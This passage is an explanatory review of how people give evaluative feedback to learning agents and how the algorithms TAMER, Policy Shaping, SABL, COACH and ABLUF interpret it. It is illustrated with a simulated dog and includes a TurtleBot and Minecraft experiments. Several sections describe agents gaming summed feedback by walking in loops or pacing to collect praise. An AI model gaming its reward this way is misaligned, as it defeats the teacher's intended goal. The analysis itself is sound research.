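The lapse in the detour example is short. The owner scolds the dog (−0.5), the dog's estimate for the detour falls from 0.6 to 0.05, and the next day it takes the correct step again. But if she had lowered her praise because the dog had become reliable, she may now be relieved and praise that step more warmly than she had all week. The dog would then earn more for taking the correct step after a mistake than it did for taking it every day.

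## Can one account of the teacher explain all three findings?

The dog's owner praises steps for being right, turns against a detour she used to welcome, and gives less praise once the dog has mastered the walk. Researchers have two main explanations for such scores. One is that she uses feedback to tell the dog what is worth doing. The other is that each score reflects the step's advantage, or how much better it is than what the dog usually does. Both could be true, since a teacher could use feedback to communicate an advantage, but in their simplest forms they predict different scores.

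### Adapting to praise or adopting the teacher's values

In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues distinguish between adapting to rewards and adopting another person's values. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys and scolds her for hoarding them. If she adapts, she learns that sharing earns praise, much as she might learn that a certain tree has fruit. If she adopts, she takes the praise as a sign that sharing is worthwhile. She may conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, or come to enjoy it for its own sake.

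The difference shows once the praise ends. A child who took the praise as information has no new reason to think sharing is bad. Ho and colleagues don't claim that the lesson lasts forever. If she never discovers any benefit, sharing will lose its value for her because of her own experience, not because the praise stopped.

A learner that adopts values also gets more information from each score. In another of their examples, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair. From the chair he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny object on it, which only she knows is a knife. The value of climbing depends on what it leads to, so from the scolding he also learns something about the counter and the object, although he has never reached either. He learns nothing about the fridge, which is just as close to the chair but not part of the plan.

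Evidence that children learn this way comes mostly from studies of whether a behaviour continues after rewards end. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, they still ate more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. In another, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to donate money they had won, and still acted on what they had learned two weeks later.

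These results are weaker evidence than they seem. A reward maximiser unlearns a behaviour by trying it and getting nothing, so time alone has no effect. If the boys had few chances to donate during those two weeks, a reward maximiser would have behaved as they did. The children who got stickers may have eaten enough of the vegetable to start liking it. Other studies found that children were more likely to follow their mothers' rules when alone if the mothers had used mild and infrequent feedback, but children who are easy to teach may need less feedback. Ho and colleagues themselves call the evidence circumstantial, because researchers have rarely tested these mechanisms with evaluative feedback.

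The account also predicts that teaching by reward and punishment is rare among animals that can't work out what others intend. Biologists have found few clear cases, though such teaching may also be hard to spot in the wild. In one study of macaques, for example, mothers puckered their lips at their infants, apparently to encourage them to walk. Infants whose mothers did this walked significantly more than the others in only one of the twelve weeks.

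### Punishment that works without hurting

If people punish to communicate, a punishment should not have to cause harm to work. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. Their conference abstract on this research, *Punishment*, adds that people sometimes prefer punishments that do no harm. People also look for the message in a punishment, and expect the recipient to learn more when the message is easier to work out.

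These experiments measured what people expect of punishment, not whether anyone learned from it. They are therefore better evidence about teachers than about learners, but interpreting scores depends on understanding teachers. Ho and colleagues (2019) cite related studies in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender signalled that he had understood the punishment as a message.

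How well a punishment communicates that an act is wrong depends on what people think of the punisher. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, had 358 people read about invented societies. In one story, an authority catches someone "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of his "jats". When readers knew only that the authority cared about justice, they judged the act to be more wrong after a punishment than after none (a coefficient of 1.28). When they read that it didn't particularly care about justice, the effect was 0.59 smaller. Radkani and colleagues describe this as a failure to communicate wrongness, although the coefficients suggest that about half of the effect remained.

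The readers were bystanders, but a learner faces the same problem. To take feedback as a message, a learner needs some idea of why the teacher gave it. A scolding from an owner in a bad mood is weaker evidence about the step than one from an owner who is paying attention.

### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that the advantage is a good model of what trainers report. Suppose a dog can take a good step with a $Q$ of 10 or a bad one with a $Q$ of 0, and takes the good one with probability $p$. Its average choice is worth $10p$, so the advantages are

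$$A(\text{good})=10-10p=10(1-p),\qquad A(\text{bad})=0-10p=-10p$$

| Probability of the good step | Advantage of the good step | Advantage of the bad step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −9 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 |

Rewards for the good step should therefore shrink as the dog learns, even if its teacher never gets tired. MacGlashan and colleagues call this diminishing returns and consider it useful because the trainer can gradually stop scoring without announcing that training is over. The last column shows a less discussed prediction, that mistakes should draw harsher punishment from a teacher whose dog rarely makes them.

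Feedback on a middling step can change sign depending on what the dog usually does. Suppose three steps have $Q$ values of 0, 5 and 10. If the dog always takes the worst step, its average choice is worth 0, so the middle step has an advantage of +5. That advantage is 0 if the dog always takes the middle step, and −5 if it always takes the best one. These calculations assume that the dog's later behaviour is the same in each case, so the $Q$ values don't change.

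An ideal trainer would need to look inside the dog to know $p$. Real trainers have to estimate it from what the dog does.

### What each account gets right

The simplest communication account is action-signalling, in which feedback does not depend on what the dog usually does. The table compares it with strict advantage. The first three scores are from the experiment with the bad, alright and good dogs, which used a slider from −50 to 50. The next two are from Experiment 2b in the nine-tile garden, where the slider ran from −1 to 1.

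| What the teacher sees | Action-signalling | Strict advantage | People's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passable step after bad walks | Punishment | Reward | 9.8 |
| The same step after passable walks | Punishment | Zero | −18.3 |
| The same step after good walks | Punishment | Punishment | −10.8 |
| A correct step early in training | Reward | Reward | About 0.89 |
| A correct step after a week of perfect walks | The same reward | Zero | 0.43 |
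| Steps that form a loop | Often a net reward | No net reward | Net reward in at least one loop from 36 of 39 people |

Advantage predicts that people will treat the passable step differently depending on the dog's record, and that rewards will shrink. Action-signalling predicts neither. But advantage wrongly predicts where scores reach zero. On the garden slider, −18.3 is equivalent to −0.37, most of the way to a scolding, and 0.43 is most of the way to praise.

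The loops are a less obvious problem for strict advantage. In a task where each step leads to exactly one tile, the advantage is

$$A^\pi(s,a)=R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s)$$

The last two terms are a potential-based reward whose potential is the state's value. At γ = 1 they cancel around any loop, leaving only the task's own rewards. If path tiles are neutral and garden tiles are bad, no loop can have a positive total reward. So if a teacher had scored every step by its advantage under one fixed policy, the reward-maximising dogs would have had no reason to go in circles.

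Action-signalling predicts the loops that people created, but it can explain shrinking rewards only if we also assume that teachers cut back on feedback that carries little information. Praise carries little information once the dog has understood, and *Social is special* suggests that feedback may follow the same rules of efficiency as conversation. However, a teacher who only wanted to save effort would probably stop responding rather than move gradually from treats to praise.

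The reversal for the passable step requires a bigger change. In the 2019 model, the probability of a score depends on the step and the target policy, but not on how good the dog is. To explain why praise can backfire, Ho and colleagues suggest adding the teacher's belief about the learner's competence. This addition could also let the model produce a reward for the bad dog's passable step. But the model would then predict little by itself, because some rule linking competence to feedback would fit almost any pattern of scores.

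### Unsure, polite or impatient teachers

Advantage could still explain both the −18.3 and the 0.43 if teachers don't know the dog's policy, but they would have to be wrong about it in opposite directions. For the −18.3, they would have to believe that the dog usually does better than it has shown, and for the 0.43, that it usually does worse.

The second error would also have to be very large. Rewards for correct steps fell by about half in Experiment 2b, so under strict advantage $1-p$ must have fallen by about half too. Suppose a teacher first thought the dog would choose the right step one time in ten. After a week of perfect walks, she would still have to expect a mistake on more than 40% of its steps. Such a dog would take 28 correct steps in a row less than once in a million attempts, and these participants tracked the dog's ability well.

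A more plausible reply is that scores reflect more than the teacher's judgement of the step. "Doing nothing" may seem cold when a dog has just done everything right, so a polite teacher could easily choose a score near "praise" even if she thought the step was no better than usual.

Research on punishment between people gives this reply some support. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* starts from the idea that people choose punishments partly with a view to how observers will judge their values and motives. Feelings also affect punishment. In *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, people played a game in which two partners could each cooperate with or betray the other. Players who could tell a partner how they felt punished betrayal less, though they were far from stopping. People teaching a cartoon dog have less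 reason to vent, and nobody was watching them, so these effects may be smaller for them.

Participants' impatience with a dog that ignores feedback could explain the −18.3. This would be easy to check, because participants scored all three walks. If so, they should have scored the first step near zero on the first walk and lower on each later one. The published comparison covers only the third walk.

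Politeness and impatience may both affect how people teach, but each explains only one of the two errors. Someone defending strict advantage would have to assume that teachers were polite in one experiment and impatient in the other.

### A score with two parts

Mixed strategies explain more with less. Suppose each score is the sum of a fixed mark for correctness and a share of the advantage:

$$F=c\,m+w\,A$$

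Here $m$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one, and $c$ and $w$ are the weights of the two parts. We set $c=2$ and $w=1$ and use the $Q$ values from the earlier examples.

| Step | Mark | Advantage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passable step, bad dog | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Passable step, passable dog | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Passable step, good dog | −2 | −5 | −7 |
| Correct step, dog that takes it one time in ten | 2 | 9 | 11 |
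| Correct step, dog that always takes it | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All five signs match people's scores, and the reward for a correct step shrinks without disappearing. The mark for correctness can still create loops with a net gain. The signs are the same for any positive $c$ smaller than $5w$, so they don't depend on a precise choice of weights. The same averages could arise if each person combined both parts or if some people marked correctness while others judged improvement.

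The formula is fitted to results already known, and it gets one detail wrong. It gives the lowest score to the good dog's lapse, but people gave the lowest average to the alright dog, though that difference was not statistically detectable. A fairer test would have bad, alright and good dogs all take the *correct* step. Action-signalling predicts equal rewards for all three, strict advantage predicts zero for the good dog, and the mixture predicts smaller rewards for better dogs, but always positive ones.

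### What state training does to both accounts

Neither simple account fits the sixteen state trainers in Experiment 1a, who rewarded any step onto the path. Under strict advantage at γ = 1, a step forward between two neutral tiles and the step straight back must have opposite scores, because one gains exactly the value that the other loses, but state trainers reward both. Action-signalling fails more directly, because it requires them to punish the step back.

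State training fits better if feedback reports the *value* of a step, as *Social is special* proposes, rather than its correctness. Suppose entering the house is worth 1, stepping onto a garden tile is worth −1, γ is 0.9 and the dog behaves perfectly after the step being judged. On the tile halfway up the left side, going up has a value of 0.81, going back down 0.66 and going into the garden −0.19. Going back down has a positive value because the dog can still turn round and go home. Someone who gave these values as feedback would look like a state trainer.

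A learner could still find the house by choosing the step with the highest score. But the difference between going forward and going back is only 0.15, while the slider's labels are 0.5 apart and people placed most of their scores close to a label. Both steps would probably get "good dog", so the learner couldn't tell which direction was better.

Advantage can also produce praise for a step back if the teacher judges each choice separately. Suppose she expects the dog to choose at random on this tile and walk perfectly afterwards. The average choice is then worth only 0.43, because the dog might go into the garden, so going back has an advantage of +0.23. In the top left corner, the dog can't reach the garden and can only go forward (0.9) or back (0.73), so going back has an advantage of −0.09 and should earn a mild scolding. A value report and a state trainer's score would both still be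 positive there. How people scored that step would therefore help to distinguish between the explanations.

State training doesn't seem to carry over to every task. The passable dog never stepped on a green tile during its detour, so a teacher who only cared about permitted tiles would have praised it. Yet at least half of the people in the steady condition gave the detour's first step −23.5 or less. Their instructions had asked for speed, unlike those for the garden.

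## How can a learner use feedback without treating it as reward?

People seem to score both the step and the dog's progress at once, but a learning algorithm has to interpret the score more simply. TAMER treats a score as a sample of the teacher's opinion of a step, while Policy Shaping treats it as evidence of whether the step is right. SABL interprets it according to the teacher's habits, and COACH treats it as a comparison between the step and what the learner does now.

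The four methods differ most when the teacher stops giving feedback. Suppose the dog is halfway up the left side of the garden and can go up (correct) or right (into the flowers). It goes up three times, and its owner praises it each time. By then the dog has learned the step, so the owner watches the next five times in silence.

### Predicting the teacher's next score

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER. The agent keeps a model $\hat R_H(s,a)$ of the score the teacher would give each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. In a small grid, the model can be a table with one number per step. After a score $f$, the agent moves that number towards the score:

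$$\hat R_H(s,a)\leftarrow \hat R_H(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,f-\hat R_H(s,a)\,]$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5 and praise worth +1, the prediction for "up" rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875.

The museum's version of TAMER didn't learn until the next key press, so the prediction would stay at 0.875 through the five silent steps. If a program instead records each silent step as a score of 0, the prediction halves at each one and ends at 0.03. The dog still goes up unless its prediction for going right is higher.

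Knox and Stone recommend giving recent scores more weight, because a trainer's standards are likely to change during a session. This helps if she starts to disapprove of a detour she used to praise. However, the model's predicted scores also fall as she gives less praise.

### Counting votes for an action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), had the agent count labels instead of averaging scores. Let $\Delta$ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, and let $C$ be the probability that a label is correct. The probability that the action is right is then

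$$P(\text{right})=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C=0.7$, three rounds of praise raise the probability for "up" from 0.5 to 0.70, then 0.84, then 0.93. Silence adds no label, so the probability stays at 0.93. If only one action can be correct, labels for the other actions count too, and scolding the learner once for going right would raise the probability for "up" to 0.97.

In comments published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a reviewer objected that counting labels essentially converts them to values. That is a fair description of the arithmetic, but the count for one step never enters the estimate for another, so a dog gains nothing by going round a loop for more praise.

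An agent using Policy Shaping normally also learns from its environment's reward through ordinary reinforcement learning. It multiplies the action probabilities it derives from feedback by those it derives from reward. Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. They scored each method on a scale where 0 matches a learner without a teacher and 1 is the maximum possible. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Policy Shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 for a learner that treated the same labels as extra reward. When the teacher labelled half the steps and 80% of the labels were correct, Policy Shaping still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). The algorithm also started with an estimate of the teacher's reliability, which is harder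 to obtain when the teacher is a person.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) set $C$ to 0.7 and used labels from 26 volunteers who judged recorded Pac-Man games. On the harder of two boards, agents averaged 413 points over 1,000 games with people's labels, 372 with labels from a simulated teacher and 354 with no labels. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, whereas people accepted several ways to win.

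The volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of the actions. Agents did best when the algorithm counted this silence as approval, even with volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. However, the recorded games were better than random play, and labelling every action in them "good" also worked better than labelling every action "bad". The result may therefore be due more to the recordings than to what people mean by silence.

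Policy Shaping has trouble with teachers who change their minds as the learner improves. If the owner praised a slow detour ten times while the dog was still unskilled, she has to scold the dog for it ten times to bring the estimated probability that the detour is right back to 0.5. A TAMER agent with a learning rate of 0.5 would need about one scolding. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the separate counts for each state with a neural network that generalises between states. In simulations this method matched or beat the alternatives on average, but it still treats labels as judgements of whether an action is right, not whether it improves on current behaviour.

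### When saying nothing is an answer

Some teachers praise good steps and ignore bad ones, so their silence is weak evidence that a step was wrong. Others respond only when something goes wrong. Loftin and colleagues built SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) to use this difference. In its model, a teacher misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, then stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ if she thinks the action was correct and $\mu^-$ if she thinks it was wrong.

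| Feedback | Probability if the action is correct | Probability if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^+)$ | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^+)$ |
| Punishment | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^-)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^-)$ |
| Silence | $(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$ | $\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$ |

SABL multiplies these probabilities over the whole history and picks the target policy that makes the history most likely. A teacher who mostly gives praise might have $\mu^+=0.1$, $\mu^-=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. She would be silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones, so each silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about six. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was correct.

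The agent rarely knows these habits in advance, so a second version, I-SABL, infers them together with the target policy. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is correct in one situation, the agent can check how often the teacher stayed silent there and use that rate to interpret silence in other situations.

The researchers sorted trainers by whether they responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones.

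| Strategy | Responds to correct actions | Responds to wrong actions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Usually | Seldom | 125 |
| Balanced | Usually | Usually | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Seldom | Usually | 6 |
| Inactive | Seldom | Seldom | 3 |

These add up to 227 "participants", but only 169 people took part in the two user studies, so the numbers probably refer to training sessions. Either way, a little over half were reward-focused.

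In both studies, people trained a cartoon dog to chase rats from a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points, and the dog had to run up, down, left or right towards it. The first study compared SABL with two learners that averaged scores. One skipped silent steps, much as some versions of TAMER do, and the other counted them as zero. SABL learned all twelve responses in 53% of sessions, and the other two did so in 17% and 19%. In the second study, I-SABL learned all twelve in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%.

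I-SABL therefore beat SABL within the second study but did no better than SABL had in the first. The first study included university students and amateur dog trainers, while the second included only dog trainers, so results from one can't be used as a baseline for the other. The task was a series of separate choices with no reward cycles to exploit, so the gap in the first study shows the benefit of modeling the teacher better, not of avoiding such cycles.

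In tests with simulated teachers, SABL learned more slowly or failed when it assumed the wrong teaching strategy. The agent had to identify one of 192 possible policies on a 15-by-15 grid. With a reward-focused teacher, it needed 65 steps on average when given the correct strategy and 153 when it assumed a balanced teacher. When it assumed a punishment-focused teacher, it failed in most runs because it interpreted silence after mistakes as approval. I-SABL, which was not given the strategy, needed 69 steps.

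### Letting the teacher replace the critic

COACH changes the policy directly. It is an actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they were. In COACH, the person takes the critic's place.

Let $\theta$ be the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and $\rho$ the agent's expected return. The policy gradient says how a small change in $\theta$ affects $\rho$:

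$$\nabla\rho=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often the agent visits each state. An agent that acts according to its own policy can follow this gradient one step at a time, with the update

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\frac{\nabla\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

as long as the feedback $f$ equals $Q$ on average. Dividing by $\pi$ corrects for the fact that the agent takes likely actions more often. Feedback that equals the advantage on average works just as well. Subtracting $V(s)$ makes no difference, because action probabilities always sum to 1 and their changes therefore sum to 0:

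$$\sum_a \nabla\pi(s,a)\,V(s)=V(s)\,\nabla 1=0$$

Individual scores can therefore be noisy, but their average has to follow the agent's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues show that, under this condition, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

For the dog, let $\theta$ contain a preference for each step, and let a standard formula (softmax) turn these preferences into probabilities. With $\alpha=1$, three rounds of praise raise the probability of going up from 0.5 to 0.73, 0.82 and 0.87. Silence makes $f$ zero, so the policy doesn't change, which is also the right response if scores are advantages.

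### The praised step after five silences

The table shows how the owner's praise and silence affect each learner. For SABL, it uses $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the settings for each type of teacher from the simulations by Loftin and colleagues.

| Learner | Number it keeps for "up" | After three praises | After five silent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, skips silent steps | Predicted score | 0.875 | 0.875 |
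| TAMER, records silence as 0 | Predicted score | 0.875 | 0.03 |
| Policy Shaping | Probability that it is right | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| SABL, expects reward-focused teacher | Probability that it is right | Over 0.999 | 0.44 |
| SABL, expects punishment-focused teacher | Probability that it is right | Over 0.999 | Even closer to 1 |
| I-SABL, no other evidence | Probability that it is right | Over 0.999 | 0.91 |
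| COACH | Probability of taking it | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Five silences are enough to outweigh three praises for the SABL learner that models its teacher as reward-focused. It now rates going right as slightly more likely to be correct, although the dog has done nothing wrong.

I-SABL avoids this at first because it attributes the feedback to a punishment-focused owner who gave a few unusual rewards. But if she has already praised correct steps elsewhere in the garden and ignored mistakes, I-SABL has good evidence that she is reward-focused, and its estimate for "up" falls to about 0.44 as well. Stronger evidence about her early habits makes I-SABL interpret her later silence less accurately, because its model gives her one strategy for the whole of training, whereas people tend to respond less once the agent does well.

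This problem had little time to develop in the rat studies, because participants ended training when they thought the dog had learned enough. A version of SABL in which $\mu^+$ rises with the agent's ability might keep the early benefit of silence and avoid the later mistakes.

COACH makes the opposite trade. It keeps the mastered step, but it also learns nothing when a reward-focused teacher deliberately ignores a mistake.

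### Half a second late

The owner in this example scores each step before the next one begins, but a robot doesn't wait for feedback before acting again. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, feedback usually arrives about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to. By then, a robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds has made 6 to 24 more decisions.

TAMER divides each score among recent actions in proportion to how likely the teacher was to be reacting to each one. For their TAMER robot, MacGlashan and colleagues assumed that the teacher's delay was uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, so about 18 decisions share each score equally. COACH instead assigns the whole score to the action $d$ steps earlier. With $d=6$, that action came 0.198 seconds before the score, which is close to the shortest delay assumed for TAMER.

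COACH then uses an eligibility trace $e$, a running record of past actions that fades over time, to reach further back:

$$e\leftarrow\lambda e+\frac{\nabla\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f e$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. At 0.95, an action's share of the credit halves in about 14 steps, or just under half a second. At 0.9999, halving takes nearly four minutes, so one score can strengthen actions from a whole training session. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.95 for ordinary scores and 0.9999 for a special large reward.

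Traces also bring back some of the trouble with summing feedback. Ignoring the delay, the total credit that one action receives is

$$f_t+\lambda f_{t+1}+\lambda^2 f_{t+2}+\dots$$

This is the discounted return from reinforcement learning, with $\lambda$ in place of $\gamma$. If scores are advantages, the later ones average zero under the agent's own policy and only add noise. But if the teacher marks each step as correct or incorrect regardless of the agent's policy, the later scores add up. The dog paced in front of the house to earn praise when the discount factor was above about 0.9, and a trace with a $\lambda$ above that value gives it the same incentive.

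COACH without an eligibility trace can learn adequately from such a teacher, because it moves towards the action with the best immediate score. It does badly with a state trainer, who praises the dog equally for going forward and going back. This praise strengthens whichever step the dog has just taken, so the step that becomes a habit can depend on chance early in training.

### Each learner with each kind of feedback

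MacGlashan and colleagues ran Q-learning, TAMER and COACH with each of three simulated teachers, 99 times per combination. The agent had to cross an eight-by-five grid to a goal worth +5 without stepping on six cells worth −1 each.

| What the teacher scores | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the forbidden cells only | Learns well | Can fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with $\lambda=0.9$ |
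| Correct actions | Fails because of loops | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Advantage over current behaviour | Mostly flounders; 14% of runs still poor after 100 episodes | Poor at first; 29% of runs never improve | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. COACH was the most adaptable if we count the version with a trace, but its best result came from a teacher that calculated the exact advantage from the agent's policy. A human teacher couldn't do this, because people can't see the policy.

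TAMER's failures in this simulation may also have a different cause from those on a real robot, where small rewards lowered the prediction. The simulation's published update rule adds $\alpha f$ to the prediction after each score without subtracting the old prediction, so a small reward can never lower it.

### The robot that unlearned after praise

The TurtleBot is a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of the co-authors trained it with a games controller that could send +1, −1 or +4. Using COACH, it learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes:

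- going to a pink ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near;
- backing away from a near ball and turning away from a far one;
- following the ball;
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder;
- going to the cylinder.

The trainer taught the last two in stages. For the cylinder, the trainer used luring, a technique from animal training. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then reinforced the whole approach with a single +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

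With TAMER, the robot learned the first three behaviours but not the two staged ones. It tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones, and TAMER cannot reinforce a long sequence with one score.

MacGlashan and colleagues then set up a case where TAMER reliably unlearned correct behavior. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, and taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects appeared, it correctly stayed still. After the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

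This happens because the update rule moves the prediction for an action toward the latest reward. Suppose the model predicts 3 for staying, because the quick rewards added up to a large score, and 2.5 for moving forward. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying to 2, so moving forward now has the higher prediction. With COACH, by contrast, any positive score makes the rewarded action more likely.

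This case is stronger evidence than the overall result of five behaviours against three. The mistake follows from TAMER's update rule and needs only a teacher whose rewards shrink, as people's do. The wider comparison rests on one expert who deliberately gave large rewards for improvement and smaller ones for mastered behaviour, the pattern COACH is designed for. The robot also ran a variant of COACH that changed the preferences directly instead of following the policy gradient, so the convergence argument doesn't strictly apply.

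### From hand-made features to raw pixels

The TurtleBot's designers had to specify which colours mattered. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that learns from raw images, and tested it in Minecraft against the original COACH and *Deep TAMER* (2017), which similarly extends TAMER.

Deep COACH stores short stretches of behaviour, each ending with a score, and keeps learning from random samples of them. The stored actions came from older versions of the policy, so the update weights each action by its current probability divided by its probability when it was taken. The update also includes a term that keeps the action probabilities fairly even, because feedback barely changes an action that is already almost certain. In the softmax example, a scolding of −1 lowers a probability of 0.99 only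 to about 0.9898. In Minecraft, the original COACH sometimes repeated one action so firmly that no amount of feedback could change it.

Replay also lets Deep COACH keep learning from the owner's three earlier rounds of praise after she stops responding, even though it stores no new examples. It can therefore strengthen a step during her silence, although the term that evens out probabilities counteracts this.

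In one task, the agent had to reach a gold block in the middle of a room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to do so consistently after a few attempts, while the original COACH did not. In the other task, the agent had to walk clockwise around the edge of the room. This is awkward to specify as a reward, because an agent that earned points at each corner would wait at one corner. Deep COACH learned to patrol, Deep TAMER went round with frequent stops, and the original COACH showed little pattern.

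Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 scores. But both trainers co-wrote the paper, and there were five trials of the first task and three of the second. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH almost always recovered after a few more updates, but Deep TAMER did not in some trials.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) says that Deep COACH performed better on every behaviour and that Deep TAMER performed poorly on all of them. This understates Deep TAMER's performance in the gold-block task, where it also reached the target reliably.

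### Teachers who aren't sure of the answer

SABL assumes that there is one correct action and that the teacher knows it, apart from occasional slips. Someone choosing the brightness of a reading lamp may be happy with several settings. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, let the probability of praise fall gradually with the distance between the action $a$ and the teacher's preferred action $a^*$:

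$$P(\text{praise})=\mu^+e^{-(a-a^*)^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad P(\text{punishment})=\mu^-\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)e^{-(a-a^*)^2/2\sigma^2}\big]$$

The teacher stays silent with the remaining probability. In this model, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ set the highest chances of *responding*, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and $\sigma$ measures how tolerant the teacher is. With $\mu^+=0.8$ and $\sigma=1$, she praises her favourite light level 80% of the time, the next level 49% and the one after that 11%.

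Three rounds of praise are therefore weaker evidence than they are in SABL. The neighbouring light level is still about 22% as likely to be the favourite as the praised one. In SABL with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, an alternative would be only 1/6,859 as likely. The algorithm, ABLUF, alternates between inferring the preferred actions and adjusting $\sigma$ to fit the feedback so far.

Forty students used it to find their preferred light levels for reading, watching videos and talking. They could also set the light directly to one of its ten levels.

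| Method | Average steps per situation | Total squared distance from the preferred level |
|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 5.96 | 13.33 |
| Setting the light directly | 7.85 | 17.75 |
| I-SABL | 8.21 | 23.22 |
| UCB, which averages scores and favours less-tried levels | 14.72 | 40.48 |

He et al. report that ABLUF was significantly better than each alternative (p < 0.01). It even needed fewer steps than people who chose the light level themselves, because those people tended to jump from too bright to too dark and then compare similar levels.

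ABLUF also outperformed I-SABL and UCB when 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats at one of six points along an edge. The rats were most likely to appear near the best point, and the likelihood fell with distance from it, following the same kind of curve as in the feedback model. This favours ABLUF, but it was still the best-performing algorithm in simulations where the teachers' feedback didn't follow such a curve.

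The model needs actions with a natural order, such as levels of brightness, which "up", "right" and "pick up the spoon" don't have. Silence was easier to interpret in the lighting study than in most training, because people could press a button marked "No Feedback", and a deliberate press is different from losing interest. Like SABL, the model doesn't account for the learner's current skill, so an owner who praises a passable step today and scolds it next week looks inconsistent.

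### Which comparison is still missing

None of these experiments had the same people train all four kinds of learner. People who had not helped design the algorithms tested SABL against score-averaging learners, and ABLUF against I-SABL. The comparisons of COACH with TAMER, and of their deep versions, used simulated teachers or the researchers themselves. Arumugam and colleagues left a study with ordinary users to future work.

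Such a study should continue after the agent has mastered the task. SABL is attractive for short lessons with a teacher who ignores mistakes, because it can learn even when the teacher gives no feedback. COACH is safer for long lessons, in which rewards shrink and then stop, provided the teacher's scores adjust to the agent's progress. Many people's scores adjust only partly, and a designer can't tell from a single "good dog" whether the praise depends on that progress. Some later systems, such as Pref-GUIDE (2025), convert scores into comparisons between stretches of behaviour instead.

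## Do comparisons between behaviours avoid these problems?

A rater who picks the better of two clips doesn't have to score consistently over time. Whether she is lenient or strict that month, her choice stays the same as long as she applies the same standard to both clips. For the dog owner who grows stricter as her dog improves, averaging her scores can rank crossing the green above the slow detour, but if she compares the two routes directly, she picks the detour at both stages.

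Comparisons have become so common that, according to Metz and colleagues, people often treat RLHF as another name for learning from preferences. To learn from them, a program needs a preference model, which is a formula for how likely a rater is to pick one clip over another. The standard one, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that the rater has a reward in mind for every step and tends to pick the clip with the larger sum:

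$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2)}}$$

Here $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the sums of the rewards in clips $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. The rewards are unknown, so the program searches for the reward function that makes the rater's choices most likely. It then trains an agent to maximise that function.

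### Two clips with the same total

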